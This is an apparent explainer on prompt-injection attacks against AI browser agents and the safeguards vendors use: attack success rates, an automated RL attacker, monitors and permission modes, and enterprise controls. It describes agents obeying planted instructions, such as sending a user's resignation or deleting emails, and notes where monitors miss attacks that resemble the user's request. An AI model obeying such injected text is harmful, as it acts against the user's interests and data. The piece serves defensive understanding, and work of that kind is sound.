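Chat mode reduces the danger because ChatGPT can't press "Send" in a tab. But an attacker may want to change ChatGPT's answer instead of stealing data. A shop could plant text on its product page to make ChatGPT rank its couch first, and the shopper would see what looks like an ordinary recommendation.

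In its manual for the Codex version of the extension, OpenAI warns that malicious page content makes the agent more likely to copy browsing history entries somewhere the user didn't intend. It also tells users to treat page content as untrusted and to review a website before letting the agent continue.

Researchers have already demonstrated this kind of theft in office software. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an indirect injection leak data without any action by the user.

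### How OpenAI tested Atlas

Users began publishing attacks on Atlas within days of its launch in October 2025. In one demonstration, a web page tampered with the user's clipboard while the agent was working, according to Fortune (2025). Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, pointed to the company's systems for quickly detecting and blocking attack campaigns. He also mentioned a logged-out mode and a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites.

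By December, OpenAI had built an automated attacker, a language model that it trained to find injections that worked on Atlas's agent. The attacker worked in a loop:

1. It proposed some text to plant in a page or message.
2. A simulator ran the Atlas agent against that text and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker used the record to improve the text, and repeated this several times before it settled on a final attack.

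OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success so that it improved with practice. It also had an advantage over outsiders because it could see the agent's full reasoning.

In the attack OpenAI published, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent finds a planted email and follows its instructions to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. It never writes the reply. Other attacks involved tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI also saw attack strategies that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had reported.

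OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the successful attacks and released the improved version to all Atlas users. This is good evidence that serious attacks were possible and that OpenAI could fix the ones it found. But it's hard to tell how safe Atlas became, because OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI concluded that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

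The later system, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI said it built the system partly because its newest models had become too good for the usual tests.

### Claude's results in 2025, and a harder test

Anthropic published the most detailed early figures on attacks against a Chrome extension. In August 2025 it ran 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, on a version of Claude that acted without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added new protections and 11.2% afterwards. In one successful attack, Claude deleted a user's emails because a message claimed security required it. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the protections reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

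In November, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attacks without safeguards and 1.4% with the improved safeguards. Anthropic still considered a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

These rates depend heavily on the attacks used, as a newer test shows. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, from August 2026, reports that no attack in the original test worked on its newest models, so the company replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers. Against these, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, about 12 times its earlier rate of 1.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning setting, but the 2025 rate was still a poor guide to what a skilled attacker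 could do.

### Results from 2026

OpenAI's newest published results from tests with its own attacks are much better. In its safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks by its automated attacker, up from 96.23%. Failures fell from about one in 27 attacks to one in 476.

The choice of model makes a large difference, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from 7 October, gives the cheaper GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13%, according to Cross. If the two reports used the same version of the test, Sol failed almost 14 times as often as Astra. Both models scored 99.99% against direct attacks, so those scores don't show the difference that matters in a browser.

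OpenAI also tested Astra with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. They used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use, with goals such as stealing data or making payments. At least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. The Decoder reports rates of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8 in a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts.

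| Test | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
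| Anthropic's new browser test, without safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% |
| Anthropic's new browser test, with safeguards | Claude Opus 5 | 0% |
| Anthropic's new browser test, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | 0.3% |

The Gray Swan results suggest that Claude was harder to attack than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different attacks or safeguards. An outside company supplied the test, but both companies reported their own results. Anthropic has since said that Mythos 5.1, from September, did better on this benchmark than any of its earlier models.

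In another test from OpenAI's safety report, which resembles ordinary browsing, the agent had a browsing task but no internet connection. It could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is a poor estimate of how often Sol would do this on real websites. The test does show that an agent may look for help in places its user never mentioned.

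There is less evidence about Google, and most of it comes from other companies. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report from April 2026, lists Gemini models as the most vulnerable of the 14 models in one benchmark. Within 100 attempts, attacks on them succeeded in up to 75.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. These results predate Gemini 4, and Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from the comparison.

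PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Google has improved a great deal since the spring. But PromptArmor sells security services, and its claim also means that a determined tester could still attack the model successfully.

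A newer model isn't always more robust. Mowshowitz points out that in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI disclosed weaker resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help. In response, OpenAI adjusted how the models handle high-risk requests. Jailbreaks and indirect injections are different problems, but the setback is a reason not to assume that Astra's 99.79% also applies to its successor.

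### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time the agent reads a hostile page. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success over *n* hostile pages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per page, 100 hostile pages give:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So the attacker would probably succeed at least once, even though 99% of individual attempts fail. The next table applies the same formula to some of the rates above, treating each as a rate per hostile page:

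| Success rate per hostile page | After 10 hostile pages | After 100 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21%, as for GPT-6 Astra | 2% | 19% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2.87%, as for GPT-6 Sol | 25% | 95% |
| 11.2%, as for Claude in August 2025 | 70% | Almost 100% |

For most people, the real risk is probably much lower, because few of the pages they visit are hostile. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack and ChatGPT read 5,000 pages for someone in a year, it would read an average of 0.5 hostile pages. At a 1% success rate, the chance of a successful attack that year would be about 0.5%. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the true figure is hard to measure.

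Repeated attack attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports that in one computer-use test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after eight. Some scenarios were evidently easy to attack, while in others nearly every attack failed, so repeating an attack often gained the attacker very little.

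Other differences make the real risk higher. An attacker who wants to reach a particular person can email them repeatedly instead of waiting for them to visit a page. The attacker can also invent an attack the tests didn't include, as the jump from 1.4% to 16.7% for Opus 4.5 illustrates. And an attack that works on one user may work on many others with the same model. If a million people each opened one hostile page, a success rate of 0.21% would mean 2,100 successful attacks.

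The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those were independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. In an earlier browser test, Mythos Preview failed once in 148 trials without safeguards, which is statistically very hard to distinguish from zero in 129.

None of these calculations accounts for the severity of an attack, and one stolen tax return could easily matter more than a hundred biased couch recommendations. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

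### What each defence leaves open

Training the model is the first defence. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from automated systems, human testers and real-world monitoring, and adds new attacks when they succeed. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-Red. Training probably contributed most to the recent improvement, since scores rose even in tests without other safeguards. But a model learns mainly from attacks that someone has already found. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers were still consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks.

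In Claude in Chrome, one set of monitors looks for injections in web content before Claude acts on it. If they detect a likely attack, they warn Claude to treat the content with suspicion. Another monitor compares each planned action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Together, the monitors cut the attacks' success rate against Opus 5 from 3.8% to zero in Anthropic's test. Against the same attacks, the 2025 monitors reduced Opus 4.5's failures only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

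Harmful actions are hardest for a monitor to detect when they resemble what the user requested. If the user asks ChatGPT to email a contractor and a hostile page supplies a false address, the user did ask for an email, so the monitor would have to detect that the address was wrong. Monitoring also reduces privacy. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude's monitor can see the latest screenshot and Anthropic can keep a copy.

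Confirmations give the user a chance to catch what the model and the monitors missed. But they work less well when users are tired of prompts, or when data leaks through a search or link that may look like ordinary browsing. An attacker may also have misled the model before the confirmation appears, so the model's explanation of why the action is necessary could be wrong. Checking the amount and recipient against what the user originally asked for is more reliable than trusting the explanation.

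Restricting websites keeps the agent away from accounts where a mistake would be expensive. Atlas paused on sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching. Anthropic blocked financial sites in its 2025 pilot, but Claude now asks for permission before using them. In ChatGPT's extension, users can block their bank's website. These restrictions don't keep hostile text out, though, because much of it can appear on respectable websites, in emails, reviews and shared documents. So approving only well-known sites gives less protection than people might expect.

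Working signed out is the strongest protection for a user's accounts. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent didn't use the browser's existing cookies, so an attacker who took control of the agent couldn't act in the user's name. OpenAI recommended this mode whenever a task didn't need a login. The Chrome extension is meant mainly for using existing logins, and OpenAI's manual for it describes no such mode. The closest equivalents are the built-in browser and a separate Chrome profile with no sensitive accounts. Even with these precautions, a page can mislead ChatGPT about what the page contains or obtain whatever the user typed into the request.

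OpenAI also advises users to give narrow instructions, which make an attack harder but don't rule it out. If a user asks ChatGPT to "Review my emails and take whatever action is needed", a planted instruction can easily look like part of the job. That is much less likely with a request like "List the three newest emails from my landlord, and don't reply".

### Whether the risk is acceptable

Critics doubt that anyone should use such agents while attacks still succeed. Willison (2025) called the 11.2% in Anthropic's first results "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing this kind of agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. According to Fortune (2025), the browser company Brave warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Brave competes with these browsers and had found a flaw in one of them, Perplexity's Comet.

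The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in December 2025 that organisations might never be able to prevent prompt injection fully and should focus on limiting the damage, Tech Digest reports. The research firm Gartner went further and advised companies to block AI browsers.

The vendors accept that the risk will never reach zero but think they can manage it. Stuckey hoped to do so through automated testing and quick responses to new attacks. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). A month later, Anthropic released its Chrome extension to all paying users, but it still tells them not to use it for financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data.

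The vendors have the better evidence on how quickly the models have improved. Willison was responding to a rate of 11.2%, and the best results are now close to zero on harder tests. But he objected to the lack of complete protection, and lower rates don't resolve that. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice fits the current evidence best, because it still works if a new attack defeats every model. A ChatGPT user following it would let the extension compare shops or fill out a conference form, but keep it out of any account where a single successful attack would do lasting harm.

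### Flaws in extensions and fake ChatGPT extensions

An extension with access to every website is an attractive target. Even if the model resisted every prompt injection, a flaw in the extension's code could give an attacker some of that access.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how researchers combined a flaw and an injection in a chain of attacks on Anthropic's extension. The chain began with an injection hidden in an email and ended with the researchers taking over accounts on several platforms. They had earlier warned about the extension's ability to run code in web pages. The attacks show that the possible damage depends on the tools an extension gives its model, as well as on how easily someone can deceive the model. They were a demonstration, not evidence that criminals have done the same.

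As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a security flaw in OpenAI's own Chrome extension, or a real attack through it, since the October update. This is only mildly reassuring, because the update is less than two months old and companies often fix a flaw before they disclose it. A successful injection could also go unnoticed, since the result would look like something the user did.

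Other extensions in the same browser are also a risk. Chrome mostly keeps extensions out of each other's private pages, but two extensions with access to the same website can both read and change it. A malicious extension could add text to a page before ChatGPT reads it, which would make a trustworthy website a source of injections. It could also press confirmation buttons on the ChatGPT website without the user's permission. The auto-clicking tool ChatGPT Confirm Reviewer already presses them at the user's request. It makes sense to remove unused extensions before giving ChatGPT control of your tabs.

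Fake ChatGPT extensions are the best-documented danger of this kind. In January 2026, researchers found at least 16 malicious Chrome extensions that posed as tools for ChatGPT users, such as ones for putting chats in folders, exporting them or managing prompts. According to Bitdefender, the extensions stole session tokens, the stored codes that keep a user signed in. With a token, an attacker can open the victim's ChatGPT account without a password, read the chat history and possibly reach connected services such as Slack or GitHub.

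Another extension, "ChatGPT Ad Blocker", copied the contents of ChatGPT pages and sent them to a private channel on the messaging service Discord. VPN Central's *Malicious “ChatGPT Ad Blocker” Chrome extension caught stealing private conversations* reports that the security company DomainTools found the extension's ad blocking was switched off while its data-stealing code still worked.

Thefts like these would expose more now than they did in January, because chats can contain text from the user's tabs. A thief could read parts of a customer database or an inbox without logging in to those websites.

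Malwarebytes' *Malicious Chrome extensions can spy on your ChatGPT chats* warns that the Chrome Web Store's review can miss malicious extensions, and that copies already installed may stay active until users remove them. The safest way to get the real extension is to start from the Plugins page in OpenAI's desktop app, because a search in the store may turn up imitations. Bitdefender recommends that anyone who finds a suspicious ChatGPT extension remove it immediately and change their OpenAI password.

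## How Gemini and Claude work in Chrome

The two closest rivals to OpenAI's extension are Gemini in Chrome, which Google builds into the browser, and Claude in Chrome, an extension from Anthropic. Both can read and operate pages where the user is already signed in, so hostile pages pose the same danger to them as to ChatGPT. The three differ mainly in when they stop to check with the user.

### What Gemini can read and do

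Google brought Gemini to Chrome for US desktop users in September 2025 and has since added other countries in stages (Rijo, 2026, *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*). Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* lists India, Japan and the UK among the supported countries, but no member of the European Union.

Gemini opens in a panel beside the page. By default it receives the content of the current tab, and the user can add up to 10 other open tabs from a menu or by typing @. A glowing underline marks each tab Gemini is using. Tagging Chrome in ChatGPT is less clear, because the user can't be sure which tabs ChatGPT will read. But Gemini sometimes reads more than the tab contains. If the user shares a Google Doc, Gemini may fetch the whole document through the user's Google account.

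Gemini operates websites through a feature called auto browse, which Google launched in January. According to 9to5Google's launch report, *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), Gemini opens a new tab with a special icon, then scrolls, clicks and types there while the panel lists each step. The clicks happen on the user's device, but the model runs in the cloud.

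Auto browse can fill a shopping cart, book a table or collect receipts. A Google vice president used it for a school lottery form of more than 10 pages, according to McNeal's *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (2026). With the user's permission, Gemini can also use Google Password Manager to sign in to a website without seeing the password.

Reading is free, but auto browse requires a subscription. Kanchwala's *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India* reports the same division on phones in India. Google first limited auto browse to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, then extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the US and India on 3 December 2026. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists daily limits of 20 tasks on Pro and 200 on Ultra. Users must be at least 18.

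Gemini Spark, a Google agent that works across a user's apps, can also use auto browse in the user's own Chrome. If the user closes the laptop, Spark may continue in a remote browser, but it has to stop when a website there requires a sign-in.

Gemini can use a website through auto browse even if the user never connected the matching app, so someone who chose not to connect Gmail could still find Gemini working in a Gmail tab.

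### What Claude can read and do

Anthropic started Claude in Chrome as a trial with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. By December, every paying subscriber had access to the beta, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes*. The extension is now generally available on all paid plans, but there is no free version. It works only in Chrome, while OpenAI's extension also runs in four other browsers.

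Claude takes screenshots of the tab it is working in and can read the page's text. The user can let it see several tabs at once by dragging them into Claude's tab group. Claude can click, type, fill out forms and download files, and it can repeat a task on a schedule, such as checking a page every morning. Anthropic also built in knowledge of how to navigate a few popular services, including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar.

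Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains each permission the extension requests. These include the page debugger but not browsing history or bookmarks, both of which OpenAI's extension requests. Claude therefore needs somewhat less access to do much the same work. On Macs, Claude can also request a login from the password manager 1Password. The user approves each request with biometrics, such as a fingerprint, and Claude never sees the password.

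For most subscribers, the side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. The session runs in Anthropic's cloud, so the user can start it in Chrome and continue it on a phone, but Chrome has to stay open because the clicks still happen there. Tasks that need files on the computer also require the desktop app. Like OpenAI, Anthropic offers a separate browser inside its desktop app. Anthropic says in *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* that the user's own tabs and logins stay separate from it.

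| | ChatGPT extension | Gemini in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Open tabs, a tab the user mentions, or the page beside side chat | The current tab and up to 10 others the user adds | The current tab and any in Claude's group |
| What operates pages | Work mode | Auto browse | Claude, in the side panel or from the desktop app |
| Who can use it | All plans, though Free and Go users may need the desktop app to operate tabs | Reading is free; auto browse needs a paid plan | Paid plans only |
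| Browsers | Chrome, Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi | Chrome | Chrome |
| Where the model runs | OpenAI's servers | Google's servers | Anthropic's servers |

### Google's security design

Google published its plan for protecting auto browse before it released the feature. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, assumes that the model reading web pages may be deceived. Google trains that model to resist planted instructions and also limits what it can do if it is deceived.

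The first limit is a second model, the User Alignment Critic. It works in four steps:

1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a cart.
2. The Critic receives a short description of the action, but none of the page's text.
3. It decides whether the action serves the user's goal, and approves or rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the planning model tries a different plan. If it keeps failing, it can return control to the user.

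The Critic never receives the page's content, so text planted there can't reach it directly. But it also has less information to work with, so it could easily miss a false email address that a hostile page supplied.

The second limit covers which websites a task may touch. Browsers already separate websites by "origin", which is roughly the first part of a web address, such as https://shop.example.com. This stops a page on one site from reading the user's email on another. An agent that works across sites could carry the data over anyway, so Google wants to give each task two lists of origins: those Gemini may only read, and those where it may also click and type. A gating function that doesn't see page content decides which origins are relevant to the task. Chrome can then withhold everything else from the model, including an unrelated company's advert on a relevant page.

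Chrome also uses a fixed rule to restrict web addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Without this rule, a deceived model could put private information into an address and open it, which would send the information to whoever runs that site.

The first version of this part of the design was incomplete because it tracked only the origins where Gemini could both read and act. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described origin limits as something Google was extending to agents. It isn't clear whether the separate read-only list is now in use.

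Another classifier checks each page for prompt injection while the planning model runs, and can block actions based on a page it flags. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

Finally, Gemini asks the user for approval before certain actions. Some of these requests follow fixed rules. Chrome checks websites against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, and Gemini asks before opening one. It also needs permission before Password Manager signs it in. Other requests depend partly on a model's judgement. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. Google similarly tells users that Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends a communication, submits a form or changes the user's data. Gemini may hand some steps back to the user, including final payment and accepting terms of service.

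### Claude's permission modes

Anthropic gives the user more control over how often Claude asks. Anthropic describes three modes, which the user picks from a menu in the chat box.

In "Manually approve" mode, Claude asks before each action. The user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. This is the most specific approval any of the three companies offers, but it is tiring. Writing one email could take five approvals: opening a new message, filling in the recipient, subject and text, and pressing "Send". Many people would probably choose to allow everything on the website after the second request.

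In the older version of the side panel, which users can still switch back to, manual approval starts with Claude writing a plan that lists the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude only has to ask again before going outside it. This is a good compromise because the user makes one informed decision instead of many small ones, although Claude has to predict which websites it will need. Anthropic left plan approval out of the newer Cowork panel, where Claude may ask a question or two before it begins.

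The Cowork panel defaults to "Automatically approve", in which a safety classifier checks each action before it runs. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about every step. The extra checks use more of the subscriber's allowance.

In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude doesn't pause for approval and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic recommends this mode only when the user completely trusts everything involved in the task, and it is hard to trust a page that much if strangers can add content to it.

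On some websites Claude needs approval for every action, whichever mode the user has chosen. Anthropic doesn't list these sites, but they probably include financial ones, since Anthropic says Claude asks before opening those. A user can remove the extra protection with one click on the approval prompt's "Always allow actions on this site" button.

In every mode, Claude must get permission before it changes permission settings, grants another service access to an account or enters potentially sensitive information, and it may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything. These rules are hard to reconcile with "Skip all approvals", where Claude supposedly never pauses, so relying on them there would be unwise. Another rule forbids Claude from carrying out instructions from emails or web content, but Claude couldn't fill out forms if it followed this rule literally.

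Neither list includes sending a message. Anthropic advises users to watch closely or switch to manual approval when Claude sends messages in their name. Both Anthropic and Google hold the user responsible for what the agent does.

### Comparing three vendors and emailing one

Suppose Priya needs a caterer for an office lunch. She has three vendors' pages open in Chrome and is signed in to her webmail. She asks the assistant to compare prices for 40 people, then write an email asking the cheapest vendor whether Thursday is free.

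The table assumes default settings and no earlier approvals. "Unclear" marks steps where the company's documentation doesn't settle what happens.

| Step | ChatGPT in Work mode | Gemini with auto browse | Claude in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tabs | Priya tags Chrome or mentions the tabs | Priya adds two tabs to the current one | Priya drags the tabs into Claude's group |
| Start the task | Doesn't ask separately | **Asks:** Priya reviews a plan and clicks "Start Task" | Doesn't ask |
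| Read the vendors' pages | **Asks** once for each website | Doesn't ask again | Asks only if its check finds a problem |
| Open the webmail | **Asks**, because it is another website | Unclear whether webmail is on the list of sensitive sites | Unclear whether webmail needs approval for every action |
| Write the email | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Unclear; asks if the text seems sensitive |
| Send the email | Unclear, but probably asks | **Asks**, if Gemini recognises the step | Unclear; may send without asking |

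ChatGPT would interrupt Priya most often. It would ask for four site approvals if each vendor has its own website, though three of those are for pages she has already opened. The most important request is the one before sending, which OpenAI promises for site tools but not specifically for the extension.

Google makes the clearest commitment that its assistant, Gemini, will ask before sending an email, though Berschadski's description of the feature for businesses gives only "a mass email" as an example. Gemini should also ask before submitting a vendor's contact form, because submitting a form is on Google's list too.

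Claude is the most likely to finish without stopping. Priya asked for an email to the cheapest vendor, so sending one matches her request and should pass the check. In manual mode she would see the "Send" step, unless she had already allowed everything on her webmail site. In the older panel, her approval of the plan might cover that step.

The comparison is where a mistake is easiest to make, but none of the three assistants is certain to ask Priya to check it before writing the email. ChatGPT asks at that point only for permission to open the webmail site. Gemini has her review a plan, but before it has compared the prices. If an assistant overlooks a delivery charge and so picks the wrong caterer, Priya could approve the email without noticing, because the address and the text would both look right. She would do better to ask for the comparison first, check it, and then ask separately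 for a draft to the caterer she chooses.

### Is a browser's own assistant safer?

Berschadski argues that the browser is one of the easiest and safest places for people and agents to work together. Chrome already tracks which tabs the user has shared and isolates websites from each other, and it can require approval before an important action.

The argument is strongest for keeping websites apart. Chrome can withhold a page from Gemini entirely, so Gemini can't leak its contents even if it is deceived. By contrast, only OpenAI's own software keeps its extension away from websites the user hasn't approved. Google can also mark the pages Gemini visited in Chrome's history, which makes it easier to find out afterwards what happened.

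The argument is weaker for the other protections. Anthropic's classifier works from within an extension to check actions against the user's request, much as Google's Critic does from within the browser, and 1Password keeps passwords away from Claude. An extension's developer could also remove adverts from a page before sending it to the model. Deciding whether a caterer's email address is genuine is as hard for a browser as it is for an extension.

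There is also little public evidence that Google's design works better in practice. Parker says Google measures how often simulated attacks succeed against the agent but gives no figures, while Anthropic has published detailed results for its extension. Google calls auto browse experimental and says that watching the task is the most important protection.

Willison expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed", mainly because of prompt injection. Parker describes prompt injection as the primary new threat to all agentic browsers, so the concern applies to Google's Gemini as well. Building the agent into the browser limits the damage from an attack but doesn't remove the cause.

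The best argument for extensions is that they let people choose their assistant. A Chrome user can install ChatGPT, Claude, or both, remove either one, and turn off Gemini's browsing. This choice affects safety because some models resist attacks far better than others, and a more robust model in an extension could be safer than a weaker one behind better barriers. The choice also matters to people in countries where Google doesn't offer Gemini in Chrome.

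Each extension gives another program access to the user's pages, and Google sets the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have to follow in Chrome. Google benefits when people use Gemini, so it has a commercial reason to present its built-in assistant as the safe one.

People should be able to pick an assistant for its quality and still have Chrome limit which websites it can access. Chrome could let any assistant declare which websites a task needs and then block all others, as Google plans to do for Gemini. Chrome's optional permissions for individual websites could already provide part of this protection, and Google could extend the rest to its rivals without giving up control of the browser.

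## What employers and websites can allow or refuse

A user who gives ChatGPT access to a tab is often sharing something that isn't entirely theirs. The tab may contain an employer's customer records, and the website ChatGPT is using has its own terms of use. Employers can enforce their decisions fairly well through settings, but websites have more trouble, and Amazon has gone to court over it.

### OpenAI's controls by plan

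What an employer can control depends on its ChatGPT plan:

| Plan | Controls for the organisation |
|---|---|
| Free, Go, Plus and Pro | None; users manage their own site approvals |
| Business | Plugins and connected apps |
| Edu | Plugins and apps, by role where the school uses roles; site rules, according to Digital Matters |
| Enterprise | Plugins and apps by role, site rules, and a switch for each way of using a browser |

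OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* covers the plugin settings for all three organisational plans. On 8 October, OpenAI began letting Enterprise and Edu administrators set plugin access by role, so a university could offer a plugin to office staff and disable it for students.

The site rules are the strongest of these controls. OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that an administrator sets a default of Allow or Block, then adds exceptions for particular websites. If two rules conflict, Block takes precedence. Members can't override a block by approving the site themselves. Uploads and downloads have their own settings, so a company could let ChatGPT read a supplier's website but not upload files to it. OpenAI lists no setting, either here or in users' own site approvals, for reading a site without sending from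 it.

Administrators can also limit a site approval to one turn, meaning ChatGPT's work on a single message, instead of a whole conversation. Someone who lets ChatGPT look up a hotel booking in webmail would then have to approve the site again before ChatGPT could email the hotel in a later turn. Administrators can also stop members from saving "Always allow" approvals.

The order of the policies matters because ChatGPT skips every policy below one with the setting "Stops after match", including the baseline for the whole workspace. For example, if the baseline blocks the payroll site but the finance team has its own policy with this setting, the block won't apply to the finance team, who are the most likely to have payroll open. Administrators can catch this by previewing the policy for a member of the team.

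OpenAI's article names the ChatGPT extension but still mostly refers to Codex. The site rules presumably apply to Work too, since Digital Matters describes them as rules for the extension. It is less clear whether the rules stop Chat from reading a blocked site that is already open, so employers should test both modes.

Workspace rules also don't cover an employee who signs in to ChatGPT with a personal account. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a partial solution, in which the company's network labels web traffic with the workspaces ChatGPT should accept. This wouldn't restrict a laptop on home Wi-Fi unless its traffic still passed through the company's network.

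### The Computer Use gap

The site rules don't apply when ChatGPT operates a browser through Computer Use instead of the extension, according to Digital Matters' account of OpenAI's documentation. Computer Use treats Chrome like any other desktop app and can read a web page from the screen.

OpenAI's Enterprise article is consistent with this report, although it doesn't explicitly describe the gap. Site rules apply to Browser Use, which covers the built-in browser and Chrome with the extension. Computer Use has separate rules for apps, and these can't distinguish one website from another. A company could therefore block its payroll site under Browser Use, but ChatGPT could still reach it if the company allowed Chrome under Computer Use.

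An Enterprise administrator can turn off Computer Use or block browsers in its app rules. Blocking only Chrome isn't enough if employees also have Edge or Firefox, and Macs and Windows computers need separate rules. It is safer to block all apps by default and allow the few that employees need, because that also blocks any browser someone installs later.

### Chrome's extension policies

An employer that manages its employees' copies of Chrome can use Chrome's policies to block the extension completely or keep it off specific sites. Chrome enforces these policies on every ChatGPT plan, even when an employee uses a personal ChatGPT account.

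Claude Skills Guide's *Enterprise Blocked Chrome Extension (2026)*, an unofficial guide, describes the ExtensionSettings policy, which sets how Chrome installs each extension and where it may run. Administrators identify an extension by its 32-character ID. The ChatGPT extension kept the Codex extension's ID, so a company that blocked Codex by ID in May has also blocked the current version.

If a site is both allowed and blocked, OpenAI's settings block it, but Chrome's allow it, according to Google's instructions for administrators. An administrator who uses Chrome's settings to block payroll.example.org but allow every address ending in example.org would therefore leave the payroll site open to the extension.

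An extension policy in Chrome doesn't apply to Edge or Brave, where the extension also works, and it doesn't affect Computer Use or ChatGPT's built-in browser. The built-in browser normally has its own logins, but members may be able to import cookies and passwords from Chrome. Enterprise administrators can turn off that import.

### A charity with donor records, payroll and webmail

Suppose a charity with nine employees has a Business plan and manages Chrome through Google's admin console. It records donors' names, addresses and gifts in an online database, pays employees through a payroll website and uses webmail. It wants ChatGPT to compare venues and fill out grant applications.

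Since OpenAI describes its site rules for larger organisations, the charity should rely mainly on Chrome:

| Website | Setting in Chrome | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Donor database | Block the extension | Someone exports donors to an online spreadsheet that the extension can read |
| Payroll | Block the extension | Payslips also arrive by email |
| Webmail | Block the extension | A mail plugin can still read messages if the charity allows it |
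| Venues and grant funders | Allow | ChatGPT submits a wrong answer in the charity's name |

Whether to allow webmail is the hardest decision, because webmail is useful for so many tasks but exposes ChatGPT to prompt injection. The charity can still allow a mail plugin to look things up if the plugin has to ask before making changes.

If a charity blocks ChatGPT from its donor database, fundraisers have to type in their notes after a phone call instead of asking ChatGPT to update the donor's record. The extra work seems worth it, since typing a note takes a few minutes and a leaked donor list can't be recalled.

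Computer Use could also open the same websites despite Chrome's policy, so the simplest precaution is to leave the ChatGPT desktop app off the computers that employees use for payroll and donor records. To test the policy, the charity should then open a harmless record on each blocked site and ask ChatGPT to read it, first in Chat and then in Work. If ChatGPT can read it, the policy has a mistake.

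### Advice to block AI browsers

Gartner advised companies in December 2025 to block AI browsers, but the products have changed since then. A company that blocked Atlas on that advice hasn't blocked the ChatGPT extension in Chrome, so it needs to update its rules even if it still agrees with Gartner.

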